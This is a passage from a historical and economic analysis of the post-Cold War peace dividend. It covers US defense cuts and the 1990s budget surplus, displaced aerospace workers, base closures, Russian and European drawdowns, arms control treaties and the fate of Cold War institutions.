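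In a 2026 article for the Tax Policy Center, *How Did The Budget Get Balanced In The Late 1990s?*, Jessica Riedl reaches a similar figure for defense, about a quarter of the improvement in the budget balance. She attributes roughly 60 percent of the improvement to the economy, including an extra 2.2 percent of GDP in tax revenue from the boom of the late 1990s. Clinton's 1993 tax increase brought in 0.7 percent of GDP, about a tenth of the total improvement.

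Lower defense spending contributed more to the improvement in the federal budget balance in the early years than later. Between 1992 and 1996 the balance improved by 3.3 percentage points of GDP, and defense accounted for 1.4 of them. Over the next four years it improved by another 3.8 points, but defense accounted for only 0.5.

In May 1996 the Congressional Budget Office forecast a deficit of $194 billion for fiscal 1998, but the government ran a surplus of $69 billion. Alan Viard of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas attributed two thirds of the difference to higher tax receipts, as a rising stock market produced large capital gains and wages grew fastest in the highest tax brackets. He attributed almost half of the rest to slower growth in medical costs.

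Defense's share of the deficit reduction also depends on the starting year. In 1986, when defense spending reached its 1980s peak as a share of GDP, the deficit was 5.0 percent of GDP. From then until 2000, the budget balance improved by 7.4 percentage points, and defense cuts accounted for 3.2 of those points, or 43 percent. Over this longer period, defense cuts did as much to eliminate the deficit as higher tax receipts.

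Elmendorf and his coauthors, who had all worked in the Clinton administration, also estimated how much of the budget's improvement came from policy rather than luck. Budgets from 1994 through 2000 turned out $2.6 trillion better than the Budget Office had projected in January 1993, and policy changes accounted for a third of that. Elmendorf and his coauthors consider a third the minimum, partly because Congress and the president also chose not to spend the surpluses. But this calculation is a poor measure of the peace dividend, because the projection already included the cuts made before 1993. The Budget Office also assumed that defense and other annually approved spending would grow only with inflation, so it did not count their shrinking share of a growing economy as a policy change.

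Schick (2000), in *A Surplus, If We Can Keep It*, argues that there would probably have been no surplus if the Cold War had continued. This is right for 1998, when defense outlays were almost $100 billion lower, after inflation, than a decade earlier. That drop was larger than the whole surplus. But by 2000 the surplus had grown to about $230 billion, and restoring the lost defense spending would not have eliminated it.

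Schick argues that the 1989 tax system would not have produced a surplus either. Both claims can be true of 1998 because the surplus was so small that removing any large contribution would have eliminated it, but they do not show how to divide the credit. His claim about taxes also relies on the rise in total receipts, much of which came from the boom. Income taxes rose from 8.1 to 10.2 percent of GDP between 1995 and 2000, although Congress passed no significant tax increase in those years.

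### Why few voters saw a dividend

Federal debt held by the public fell from 49.5 percent of GDP in 1993 to 34.7 percent in 2000. Households receive no direct payment when the government borrows less, and few could have connected the decline in debt with a base closure or the end of a missile program.

Other changes in the budget more than offset the first savings. Between 1989 and 1992, defense spending fell from 5.6 to 4.9 percent of GDP, but the deficit rose from 2.8 to 4.7 percent. The country went through a recession, tax receipts fell by 0.8 percentage points of GDP, and entitlement spending grew by 1.3 points. The government was also paying for the collapse of hundreds of savings and loan institutions.

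By the time Congress debated how to use the dividend, much of it was already built into the government's budget plans. Reischauer (1992), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the administration's 1991 plan had put defense budgets for 1993–97 more than $350 billion below their 1990 level, after inflation. Most proposals in Congress would have cut another $100 billion to $125 billion. But domestic and international programs would have needed about $135 billion just to keep their 1992 purchasing power within the budget caps. Deficits over the same five years were expected to total more than $960 billion, even excluding the temporary effects of the recession. Reischauer concluded that the claims on the dividend far exceeded the money available.

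Domestic programs grew later in the 1990s. Schick reports that, after inflation, the domestic spending Congress approves each year fell by more than 15 percent in the 1980s and rose by more than 25 percent in the 1990s. He believes most of the defense savings that the government spent elsewhere went to these programs. Yet they grew more slowly than the economy, and their share of GDP fell from 4.5 percent in 1981 to 3.2 percent in 1999.

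The surpluses were brief. In 2001 the new Bush administration won a large tax cut, the economy fell into recession, and the September 11 attacks reversed the decline in defense spending. According to the Congressional Budget Office (2009), a surplus of 1.3 percent of GDP in 2001 became a deficit of 1.5 percent a year later.

### Did the cuts help the economy?

Reischauer expected defense cuts to hurt the economy at first and help it later, but only if the government saved or invested the money. When the government borrows less, more private savings are available for businesses to invest in equipment and buildings, which eventually raise incomes. He estimated that cutting annual defense spending by $30 billion to $40 billion, about half a percent of GDP, and permanently using the savings to lower the deficit could eventually raise consumption per person by about 1.5 percent. The gains would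 not begin for five to ten years.

The job losses would come much sooner. Each $10 billion cut in defense outlays could eliminate about 200,000 jobs among troops, civilian officials and contractors' employees, so a $40 billion cut could eliminate about 800,000. Reischauer thought total employment would fall by less than a third of that number at the worst point, and only temporarily, because many of those people would find other work. The economy typically added 1.85 million jobs a year.

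If the government instead used the dividend for tax cuts or benefits, consumers would buy more and most of the losses in total employment would disappear. Most of the long-term gain would also disappear, because the country would have no additional investment.

Other forecasters expected no gain even in the long run. *Forecasting the effects of reduced defense spending (1992)*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that projects several economic series from how they moved together in the past. It forecast lower national output in both the short and the long run, even if the savings went to reducing the debt. American defense spending had changed most during wars and rearmament, so the model may wrongly attribute to military spending some of the effects of other events in those years.

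The strong economy of the late 1990s does not settle the disagreement, because the technology boom also contributed to that growth. Reischauer's long-term forecast, which depended on a permanent reduction in the deficit, was never tested.

In *The Peace Dividend*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, Knight, Loayza and Villanueva (1996) examined whether military spending slows economic growth, a question on which earlier studies had disagreed. They added military spending to a standard growth model and estimated its effects with panel data, which follow many countries over several periods. This let them account for lasting differences between countries that would distort a simple comparison of high and low spenders. They estimated that military spending slowed growth by reducing investment and by directing resources to less productive uses.

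Knight and colleagues then used the model to simulate two sets of cuts, described in the 1995 version: the reduction most regions had already made by the late 1980s, and a further reduction that might follow a secure global peace. Both substantially raised how much economies could produce in the long run. These results are simulations, not measurements of what happened after the cuts. They also depend on governments putting the money to better use, and an average across many countries may not describe the United States, whose defense industry also developed technology for civilian products.

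### Paying troops to leave

The active forces shrank by 550,000 people between 1990 and 1995. The services could make some of these cuts by recruiting less, but doing only that would have left them with too many experienced people and too few beginners. Dismissing experienced people was harsh because service members then earned a pension only after 20 years, so someone forced out after 12 would get none.

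In 1991 Congress therefore allowed the services to pay people in the middle of their careers to resign. Those who accepted could choose between two payments:

- The Special Separation Benefit was a lump sum equal to 15 percent of annual basic pay for each year served.
- The Voluntary Separation Incentive was a yearly payment equal to 2.5 percent of annual basic pay for each year served. It continued for twice as many years as the person had served.

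A sergeant with ten years of service and basic pay of $20,000 could take $30,000 in a lump sum or $5,000 a year for 20 years. A 1992 law also let the services offer early retirement, with a reduced pension, after 15 years. The Pentagon could pay civilian employees up to $25,000 to resign or retire.

These offers delayed the savings from the drawdown. Reischauer warned that removing career personnel could raise costs in the year they left, largely because of the new payments. Recruiting fewer people saved money immediately, but not much, because new recruits earned little.

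The Congressional Budget Office's illustrations of deeper cuts limited the reduction in active troops to 110,000 a year, so that the services would probably not have to dismiss many career personnel. The actual reduction between 1990 and 1995 also averaged 110,000 a year.

### What happened to aerospace workers

Employees of private contractors had no claim to these payments. According to The American Prospect, defense contractors eliminated 922,000 manufacturing jobs between 1987 and 1996. The losses were concentrated in a few places. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported RAND's estimates for the aerospace industry between 1989 and 1994:

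| | Share of the country's aerospace jobs | Share of its own aerospace jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | about 25% |
| California | 25% | 40% |
| Los Angeles County | about 10% | nearly half |

By these figures, California accounted for about two fifths of the national loss, and Los Angeles County alone for nearly a fifth. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston estimated that defense cuts had directly reduced total employment in New England by 1.7 percent since 1989, almost a third of the region's net job loss.

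Many laid-off workers did not find new jobs quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness* describes research that used unemployment-insurance records to follow two groups of California workers, one laid off in 1989 and the other between April 1991 and June 1992. In the second group, 84 percent were out of work for a few weeks to a year. Unemployment lasted 27 weeks or more for 42 percent of workers over 55 and 41 percent of engineers. California's unemployment records also show that Black aerospace workers lost their jobs at higher rates than white workers, stayed unemployed longer and ended up in worse jobs.

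The researchers counted people as employed only if they had found work at other California companies, so they would have missed anyone who moved to another state or became self-employed. California's severe recession is a harder problem, because workers in many industries were struggling. To learn whether defense workers fared unusually badly, a study has to compare them with others who lost similar jobs.

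*Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers* makes that comparison, using California administrative data on aerospace workers and workers from other industries that make durable goods, such as machinery. Some aerospace workers suffered substantially, but their experiences were not appreciably different from those of the other group. This is good evidence against the claim that defense workers were uniquely hard to reemploy. It doesn't show that they fared well, since factory workers who lost their jobs in the early 1990s often did poorly whatever they had made.

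The unemployment figures understate the problem because they don't measure pay. In March 1996 the Los Angeles Times reported on a Rutgers University study that found clothing manufacturing was one of the fastest-growing industries in Los Angeles County. Clothing jobs there paid an average of $17,500 a year, compared with $48,900 in aerospace. The comparison shows how the county's mix of jobs was changing, but not what happened to individual engineers, few of whom probably took clothing jobs.

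A New England survey cited by The American Prospect comes closer to measuring personal losses. Eighteen months after their layoffs, at least 30 percent of the workers who had sought assistance were unemployed or in training, and a sizable minority of those with new jobs had lost at least half their earnings. Because people who seek help are more likely to be in trouble, the survey probably overstates the losses of defense workers as a whole.

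### What happened to towns that lost bases

Towns near closing bases generally did better than they had feared. A RAND study, *The Effects of Military Base Closures on Local Communities* (Dardia, McCarthy and colleagues, 1996), examined three California communities near bases that closed in the early 1990s. It compared changes in their population, school enrollment, employment, retail sales, city revenues and housing with official predictions, similar communities that had kept their bases, and other communities in the same county.

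The base closures had noticeable effects, but these were milder than predicted and mostly stayed near the bases. Other economic developments partly offset them. The study uses several comparisons, which makes it more convincing than a simple count of jobs before and after, but it followed only three places for a short time, so they cannot represent the whole country.

*Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures* (Hooker and Knetter, 2001) covered many more places, estimating how closures between 1971 and 1994 affected employment and income in the surrounding counties. Communities often feared a large multiplier, the total number of jobs a county loses for each job that leaves with the base. With a multiplier of 1.8, for example, a county that lost 1,000 base jobs would lose another 800 as shops and restaurants lost customers. The estimated multipliers were mostly below one.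 Employment losses were mostly limited to the military jobs that moved away, and income per person hardly changed.

A likely reason is that bases have their own shops, housing and clinics, so troops spend less in town than other workers do. The finding about income is only partly reassuring, because income per person can stay the same in a county that is losing people and jobs. The data also end in 1994, before many of the closures from the four commission rounds had taken effect.

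Other evidence from county records suggests that local businesses eventually lost more. During the drawdown, each service member cut led to the loss of 0.4 private-sector jobs in the same year and 1.2 cumulatively. Part of the difference may arise because these figures measure cuts in personnel rather than complete closures, and a base that shrinks does not free its land and buildings for new employers.

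Many closed bases did attract employers, and GAO tracked recovery partly by comparing the civilian jobs lost at each base with the jobs created there. By official counts, the communities together replaced more than half of the civilian jobs, but the results varied widely:

| Base | Year closed | Civilian jobs lost | New civilian jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pease, New Hampshire | 1991 | 400 | 4,517 |
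| Chanute, Illinois | 1993 | 1,035 | 1,723 |
| Lowry, Colorado | 1994 | 2,275 | 1,490 |
| Griffiss, New York | 1995 | 1,191 | 1,475 |

These counts leave out the departing troops, who outnumbered the civilians at many bases. They also do not show whether a new employer would have opened elsewhere in the area if the base had stayed. In *Economic Renewal (1999)*, a government account of base reuse, the former mayor of Rantoul, Illinois, where Chanute closed, says most residents agreed they were better off than before. The account credits local leadership and a strong national economy, but not every town had both.

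Rural areas had the most trouble. The Congressional Research Service concluded from existing research that closures generally did not have the dire effects communities expected, but that the effects could be greater in rural areas and recovery slower. In a group of 83 counties with closures, one third did not regain as many civilian jobs as they had lost. A remote base may have been the only large employer for many miles, and it has fewer possible tenants nearby for its hangars and offices than a base near a large city.

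### Conversion

Conversion means moving workers, companies, laboratories or land from military to civilian use. In October 1992 Congress passed the Defense Conversion, Reinvestment, and Transition Assistance Act. The act provided help for displaced workers, departing troops and affected communities, and money for "dual-use" technology, which has both military and civilian applications.

The Clinton administration used the act to start the Technology Reinvestment Project in 1993. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran it with several civilian agencies. Teams of companies, universities and laboratories competed for grants to develop dual-use products, and generally had to pay at least half the cost. The project was meant to help defense companies enter civilian markets and to give the military access to cheaper commercial technology.

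These aims sometimes conflicted, because a product that could save a struggling defense supplier might be of little use to the Pentagon. Many Republicans considered the project a subsidy for civilian industry from the defense budget. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, Congress took back some of the project's money and then stopped funding new competitions. The project had lasted about three years, too short to show whether most of the new products would sell.

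Critics who think conversion failed can point to how few people and companies it reached. The Economic Roundtable, a Los Angeles research organization, found in the early 1990s that only one to two percent of Los Angeles County's laid-off aerospace workers were being retrained, although many received brief help looking for work. It also found that large defense companies could not easily adapt their technology and factories to commercial products, while smaller companies had better prospects.

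*California's Shrinking Defense Contractors* (Vernez, Dardia and colleagues, 1996) examined 25 small suppliers in southern California. Few had used federal conversion programs, but quite a few had received state money to retrain workers. Electronics and materials companies were generally better at replacing lost military sales than machine shops and makers of aircraft parts. This suggests a company's chances depended heavily on what it already knew how to make. The sample was too small to show how common each outcome was.

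The opposing case is that a growing economy replaced the lost jobs without much help. The Mercatus Center's *US Federal Budget Restraint in the 1990s* points out that unemployment fell from 7.8 percent in 1992 to 4.0 percent by 2000. It fell even from 1992 through 1995, while the government was still cutting defense. This agrees with Reischauer's forecast that the national economy would create far more jobs than the cuts eliminated.

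The growth argument is convincing on the number of jobs but weaker on their quality and timing. The national unemployment rate counts a former engineer in a low-paid job as employed, and companies had laid off many aerospace workers by 1992, years before the strongest part of the boom. The Rutgers study (Center for Urban Policy Research, 1996) argued that Los Angeles would need a long-term effort by government, business and unions to create jobs that could support a family.

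Federal programs were little used, perhaps because conversion was a bad idea or because the government spent too little for too short a time. Given the evidence on displaced workers, the better criticism may be that the government chose whom to help by industry. If aerospace workers fared about as badly as other factory workers, a person who lost a job making car parts had as good a claim to retraining as one who had made missiles.

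## How did Russia and Europe reduce their forces?

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years and disband six tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's forces shrank much faster, mainly because the new government could not pay for them. Western European governments made smaller and more orderly cuts, closer to the American ones.

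### How far Russian spending fell

In January 1992 Russian legislators approved a budget that cut funding for arms purchases by 87 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Slashes Defense Budget* (1992). Deputy Prime Minister Yegor Gaidar was trying to end runaway inflation by balancing the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Conventional Armed Forces* (1997) puts the cut in hardware spending at 80 percent and adds that later governments never reversed it. The army bought 1,700 tanks in 1990 and 40 in 1994. The air force bought no combat aircraft in 1996.

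Russia cut its purchases of tanks, artillery and aircraft more than its purchases of long-range nuclear missiles, because it was relying more on nuclear weapons as its other forces weakened. *The Future of the Defence Industries*, a 1994 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, includes the Russian Defense Ministry's own figures. Between 1991 and 1992, the value of purchases fell by 97 percent for tanks and field artillery and 80 percent for aircraft, but by only 55 percent for intercontinental missiles and 39 percent for submarine-launched missiles.

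Total spending is much harder to measure. Julian Cooper estimates that military spending fell from $257 billion in the Soviet Union in 1987 to $24.1 billion in Russia in 1997, or from 16.6 to 3.8 percent of national output (appendix to Sköns, Courades Allebeck et al., SIPRI Yearbook 1998). The 1987 figure covers the whole Soviet Union, and SIPRI puts Russia's share of Soviet military spending in 1989–91 at about two thirds. If Russia's share was the same in 1987, its spending fell from about $170 billion, a drop of about 86 percent.

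The Federation of American Scientists cites two higher estimates for the late 1990s, $41.7 billion and about $65 billion. The estimates vary widely partly because rubles are hard to convert to dollars. The table gives two versions of the Russian defense budget, in billions of dollars, by Vitaly Shlykov, an economist who had worked for the Soviet General Staff.

| | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
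| At the market exchange rate | 7.4 | 18.0 | 12.8 | 15.1 |
| Adjusted for what rubles could buy in Russia | 28.7 | 40.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 |

At the exchange rate, the budget doubled in three years. Adjusted for purchasing power, it fell by more than a third.

Inflation caused similar confusion about spending in rubles. The Finance Ministry official in charge of defense put 1992 spending at 65.5 billion rubles, and the finance minister put it at 93.7 billion, both in 1991 prices. Russia's share of the 1991 Soviet military budget had been 80.9 billion, so spending fell by 19 percent according to the first figure or rose by 16 percent according to the second. SIPRI suggests that one official may have meant the planned budget and the other actual spending.

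The level of Soviet military spending before the drawdown is also uncertain. *Russian Military Budget Expenditures* quotes Gorbachev's memoirs, where he recalls learning that the military took 40 percent of the state budget, not the 16 percent he had been told.

By 1997 Russia's Defense Ministry could not count on receiving the money it was budgeted. The ministry asked for 260 trillion rubles that year, the government requested 160 trillion from parliament, and the two sides settled on 104 trillion. The government then proposed cutting that to 83 trillion because it had collected too little tax. In 1996 the ministry had received only about 60 percent of its approved budget.

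Despite these problems, all the estimates point to a very deep cut. Even $65 billion would be about 60 percent below Russia's share of Cooper's Soviet total, roughly twice the American percentage decline.

### Why the arms plants did not convert

When arms plants lost their military orders, Russian officials told them to make civilian goods. *Russia's Defense Industry Feet of Clay* (Kalinina and Kozyulin, 2010) describes missile factories switching to teapots and garden tools. *Reevaluating U.S. Defense Conversion Assistance to Russia* (2013) distinguishes three attempts at conversion. In the late 1980s the Soviet government assigned more civilian production to arms plants, in 1992 Russia cut off most state support, and for the rest of the decade it tried a more gradual approach. None of these attempts worked well, and officials estimated that conversion would cost $150 billion, which the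 government did not have.

In *The Price of the Past*, Brookings economist Clifford Gaddy (1997) attributes the failure to the plants' loss of privileges. The Soviet state had favored the arms industry by setting prices and restricting where people could live and work. Gaddy argues that market prices and freedom of choice removed many of these advantages. Plants had to pay much more for energy and other supplies, skilled workers could leave for private companies, and shoppers could buy better goods than the teapots and other consumer products that arms plants made.

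Civilian output at Russia's defense plants did not grow as military output fell, which suggests that converting them to civilian production was not working. Gaddy (1996) reports in *No Turning Back* that their civilian output was fairly stable through 1993, then fell in 1994 and 1995 at least as fast as military output. By 1995 the plants were making barely a ninth of the arms they had made in 1990.

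Few Russian defense plants closed. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government merged more than 1,800 defense enterprises into fewer than 500 between 1992 and 1997 without closing any plants. Subsidies and bank loans kept many plants in business. In 1992 some kept producing weapons that nobody had ordered. Tank production fell by only a third that year, to 675, although the Defense Ministry had almost stopped buying tanks.

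More than 2.5 million of the defense industry's 5.5 million workers left after the Soviet breakup. Many of those who stayed went unpaid for months. In June 1997, workers at a submarine repair yard near Vladivostok, who had received no wages for nine months, blocked the Trans-Siberian Railway. Others cut the power to a newly repaired nuclear submarine so that the navy could not take it away without paying.

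Gaddy's account explains why Russian plants were so badly prepared for a market economy, but conversion has a poor record elsewhere too. Kapstein, in *Economic Conversion in Perspective*, concludes that converting individual plants has generally failed, and that governments do better to keep the whole economy growing and retrain workers. American contractors also struggled with conversion, but the American economy grew for most of the decade, while Russia's shrank.

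### A collapse compared with a planned reduction

The table compares the two countries' forces, using figures that the Congressional Research Service took from the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Troop numbers are in thousands.

| | Soviet Union, 1986 | Russia, 1996 | Change | US, 1986 | US, 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops | 4,300 | 1,270 | −70% | 2,144 | 1,484 | −31% |
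| Divisions | 216 | 61 | −72% | 32 | 22 | −31% |
| Tanks | 53,200 | 17,650 | −67% | 15,012 | 10,900 | −27% |
| Combat aircraft | 7,365 | 5,160 | −30% | 7,225 | 4,466 | −38% |
| Attack submarines | 360 | 87 | −76% | 97 | 78 | −20% |

Soviet forces shrank partly because Ukraine and other new states took over the troops and weapons on their territory. Estimates of the number of Russian troops vary from 1.2 to 1.8 million.

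The United States disbanded whole divisions and kept the remaining ones fairly well funded. In 1996, Russia had slightly fewer troops than the United States but almost three times as many divisions, most of them badly undermanned. General Anatoly Kvashnin, the chief of the General Staff, said the army had kept these units to protect senior officers' jobs. American and Russian specialists thought that between zero and eight of Russia's divisions were ready for combat.

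Russia also kept a larger share of its aircraft than the United States did, but a lack of repairs and spare parts had grounded more than half of them. Russian military pilots flew 20 to 30 hours a year, while American fighter pilots averaged 250. In a planned reduction, a government can choose which units to keep and pay for their upkeep, but Russia's military funding was falling faster than its leaders could agree on what to cut. Many specialists in 1997 feared a mutiny or a coup, though neither happened.

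### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE. It set equal limits on the weapons each alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains:

- 20,000 tanks
- 30,000 other armored combat vehicles
- 20,000 artillery pieces
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

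Equal limits required much larger cuts in the east, where the Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and artillery. Governments had until November 1995 to destroy or convert the excess, and together they eliminated more than 50,000 weapons.

Each country declared every year how many of these weapons it had and where it kept them. Foreign inspectors could visit a declared site at short notice to count them, and they also watched weapons being destroyed. Up to an annual quota, a government could not refuse inspections of declared sites, but it could refuse inspections elsewhere on its territory. The limits applied only west of the Urals. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the mountains, although it later promised to destroy some of them.

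When the Soviet Union broke up, its successors had to divide its allowance. In May 1992 Russia received 6,400 tanks and Ukraine 4,080, with the rest going to smaller states. That July, the treaty's members added political commitments on troop numbers, which SIPRI lists alongside the forces they had at the time:

| | Troop ceiling | Troops in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (west of the Urals) | 1,450,000 | 1,298,299 |
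| Ukraine | 450,000 | 509,531 |
| Poland | 234,000 | 273,050 |
| Hungary | 100,000 | 76,226 |

Russia was already below its troop ceiling. Ukraine was above its own but planned to go well below it, to between 300,000 and 350,000 troops by 2000. Lack of money usually limited these countries' forces more than the agreement did. The treaty mattered more for making governments destroy weapons that poor ones might otherwise have stored, and for giving neighbors reliable information about what was left. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

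### Nuclear weapons: START and the 1991 pledges

Bush and Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991, nine years after negotiations began. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Each side could confirm by satellite that the other had blown up missile silos and cut up bombers. The two governments also exchanged detailed data and let inspectors check it, for example by counting the warheads on a missile. American monitors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia. The treaty required each side to destroy missiles, launchers and bombers, but allowed it to store the warheads it removed.

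The breakup of the Soviet Union left strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The last three agreed in 1992 to give theirs up, and the START I arms reduction treaty took effect in December 1994. The last of their warheads went to Russia in 1996. The United States and Russia met the treaty's limits by December 2001. START II would have cut each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads, but it never took effect.

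These treaties did not cover short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and torpedoes. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control the Soviet ones. On September 27, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and destroy them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he also promised to stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on ships and attack submarines under normal circumstances. Gorbachev responded on October 5 with similar promises, including one to eliminate all nuclear artillery shells, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed them the following January.

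Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the method "unilateral-reciprocal" because Bush acted without waiting for an agreement but challenged Moscow to do the same. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush took up ideas Gorbachev had proposed years earlier. A small group of American officials prepared the initiative in three weeks. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the two announcements covered 4,300 American weapons and an estimated 12,000 Soviet ones.

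The American nuclear stockpile fell from 21,392 to 10,979 warheads in four years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016), which credits the pledges with most of the reduction. That may overstate their effect, since 4,300 weapons would be only about two fifths of the reduction.

Moving this fast left neither side able to check the other's cuts. Corin, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the pledges were politically but not legally binding and included no means of verification. Satellite images can show a missile silo but not the number of artillery shells in a bunker. Bush could accept this risk because the United States had little use for most of these weapons once Soviet armies were leaving central Europe. He would have had more trouble defending unverified cuts to the long-range missiles that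 deterred an attack on the United States.

### Paying Russia to dismantle weapons

The Soviet successor states had promised to destroy thousands of weapons but could hardly pay their soldiers. In late 1991 Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget to help them. The effort became known as the Nunn-Lugar program, after the law's sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

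The U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction program paid for equipment and contractors to destroy missiles, silos, bombers and submarines, and for safer transport and storage of warheads. According to the program's own figures, it had helped deactivate more than 7,500 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles by 2012. START I already required much of this work, but the money made it easier for the Soviet successor states to comply, and American officials could see what it had bought. Russia let the program's main agreement lapse in 2013.

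State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that weapons experts, who were harder to monitor than missiles, would sell their knowledge abroad. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar center opened in Ukraine. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* describes how Russia later prepared to leave the Moscow center. Russia left in 2015, and the center moved to Kazakhstan.

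Deborah Ball, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tested whether such grants worked by surveying 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists for *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Among the half who had received Western grants, 12 percent would consider such a move, compared with 25 percent of the others. Scientists who had worked on weapons were neither more nor less willing than those who had not.

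Scientists who win grants may differ from those who do not, for instance by having better prospects at home. Ball and Gerber partly answer this objection by showing that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Some doubt remains because the grants were not assigned at random. The State Department program that supported the Moscow center also paid for the survey, so it had an interest in a favorable result.

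The survey also missed many of the people who mattered most, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes and Ball and Gerber had to draw their sample from twenty others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) reached five of the closed nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. It found worsening conditions and concluded that a significant share of experts might sell their services. Both surveys measured what scientists said they might do, which is a poor guide to how many would leave.

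### Cuts in the rest of Europe

Britain announced its main reductions in July 1990, eight days before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Under a review called Options for Change, it planned to cut the armed forces by about 18 percent, to 255,000, by the mid-1990s. The army would shrink to about 120,000 soldiers, and British forces in Germany would shrink by roughly half. Like Powell's Base Force, the plan set a smaller target size and gave the services several years to reach it.

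Germany's limit was part of the agreement that allowed the country to reunite. In September 1990 the two German states signed a treaty with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. It capped the united country's forces at 370,000, down from a combined total of more than half a million. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its troops from East Germany by the end of 1994 and accepted that a united Germany could belong to NATO. The last Russian troops left in August 1994.

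Western Europe reduced its armed forces from 3.7 million to 2.9 million between 1989 and 1999, a fall of 21 percent. European governments have since begun to rearm.

The former Soviet allies cut weapons purchases much more sharply. Czechoslovakia spent 12.2 billion korunas on procurement in 1989 and 1.2 billion in 1992, a fall of 90 percent before adjusting for inflation. Hungary decided in 1989 to cut its defense budget by more than 35 percent within two years. In Poland, procurement fell from 23 to 10 percent of military spending between 1989 and 1993, while the share for personnel rose from 39 to 52 percent. SIPRI observes that governments found it much easier to stop buying equipment than to reduce pay and pensions.

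### World military spending

World military spending peaked in 1987. Sköns and colleagues estimate that it then fell by an average of 4.5 percent a year from 1988 to 1997, a total decline of more than a third, to about $740 billion. The United Nations' *Global military expenditures* gives a similar fall, from $1.2 trillion in 1985 to $809 billion in 1998.

The former Soviet Union accounts for a large part of the global decline in military spending. Its successor states together spent about a tenth as much in 1997 as the Soviet Union had in 1988. If Cooper's estimates are comparable with the world total, the fall in Moscow's spending made up about half of the global decline. The world figure therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of the estimates of Soviet spending. North American spending fell by about a third over the ten years.

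By contrast, military spending over the same ten years rose by 9 percent in the Middle East and by about 25 percent in both South and East Asia. The Cold War had not been the main reason for many of the rivalries there, and Asia's fast-growing economies could afford larger forces. Worldwide spending stopped falling in 1998 and had risen 5 percent by 2000, according to SIPRI.

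## Which Cold War security institutions survived, and which were closed?

The American armed forces shrank by about a third, but most of the institutions that the United States had built or joined for the Cold War outlasted it. NATO, the intelligence agencies, the nuclear weapons laboratories and draft registration all survived, as did secrecy rules dating from the 1940s. Congress and several presidents closed some well-known institutions, but other offices took over most of those institutions' work.

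The table lists the surviving institutions first, then the closed ones. It shows whether each institution still exists in law, what happened to its funding in the 1990s, what happened to its mission, and whether it kept its powers. Legal status alone is not enough, because an agency can keep its name after losing its purpose, and the staff of a closed agency can continue their work in another department.

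| Institution | Law | Money | Mission | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Still exist | Down a fifth from 1989, but far above 1980 | Moved from the Soviet Union to weapons proliferation, terrorism and regional conflicts | Kept |
| NATO | Treaty still in force | Members cut their own forces | Added peacekeeping and new members | Kept, and first used in combat |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | All three remain | Fell, then recovered | Maintaining old warheads instead of designing new ones | Lost explosive testing |
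| Draft registration | Still in force | Small and steady | Insurance against an unforeseen war | Kept, without the power to draft |
| US export controls | Statute lapsed in 1994, new one in 2018 | Always small | Moved from the Soviet bloc to other countries | Mostly kept, through emergency orders |
| Agency for International Development (USAID) | Survived the 1998 reorganization | Staff down 27 percent, 1993–98 | Little change | Lost some independence |
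| COCOM, the Western committee on exports to communist countries | Ended in 1994 | Always small | Passed to a weaker successor | Lost each member's veto |
| Strategic Air Command | Ended in 1992 | Passed to other commands | Passed to other commands | Passed to other commands |
| Civil Defense Act | Repealed in 1994 | Already small | Absorbed into disaster planning | Mostly moved to another law |
| US Information Agency (USIA) | Ended in 1999 | $1.1 billion in its last year | Split between the State Department and a broadcasting board | Mostly moved |
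| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) | Ended in 1999 | Fell by about a third in its last years | Passed to the State Department | Lost its independent voice |

### The intelligence agencies

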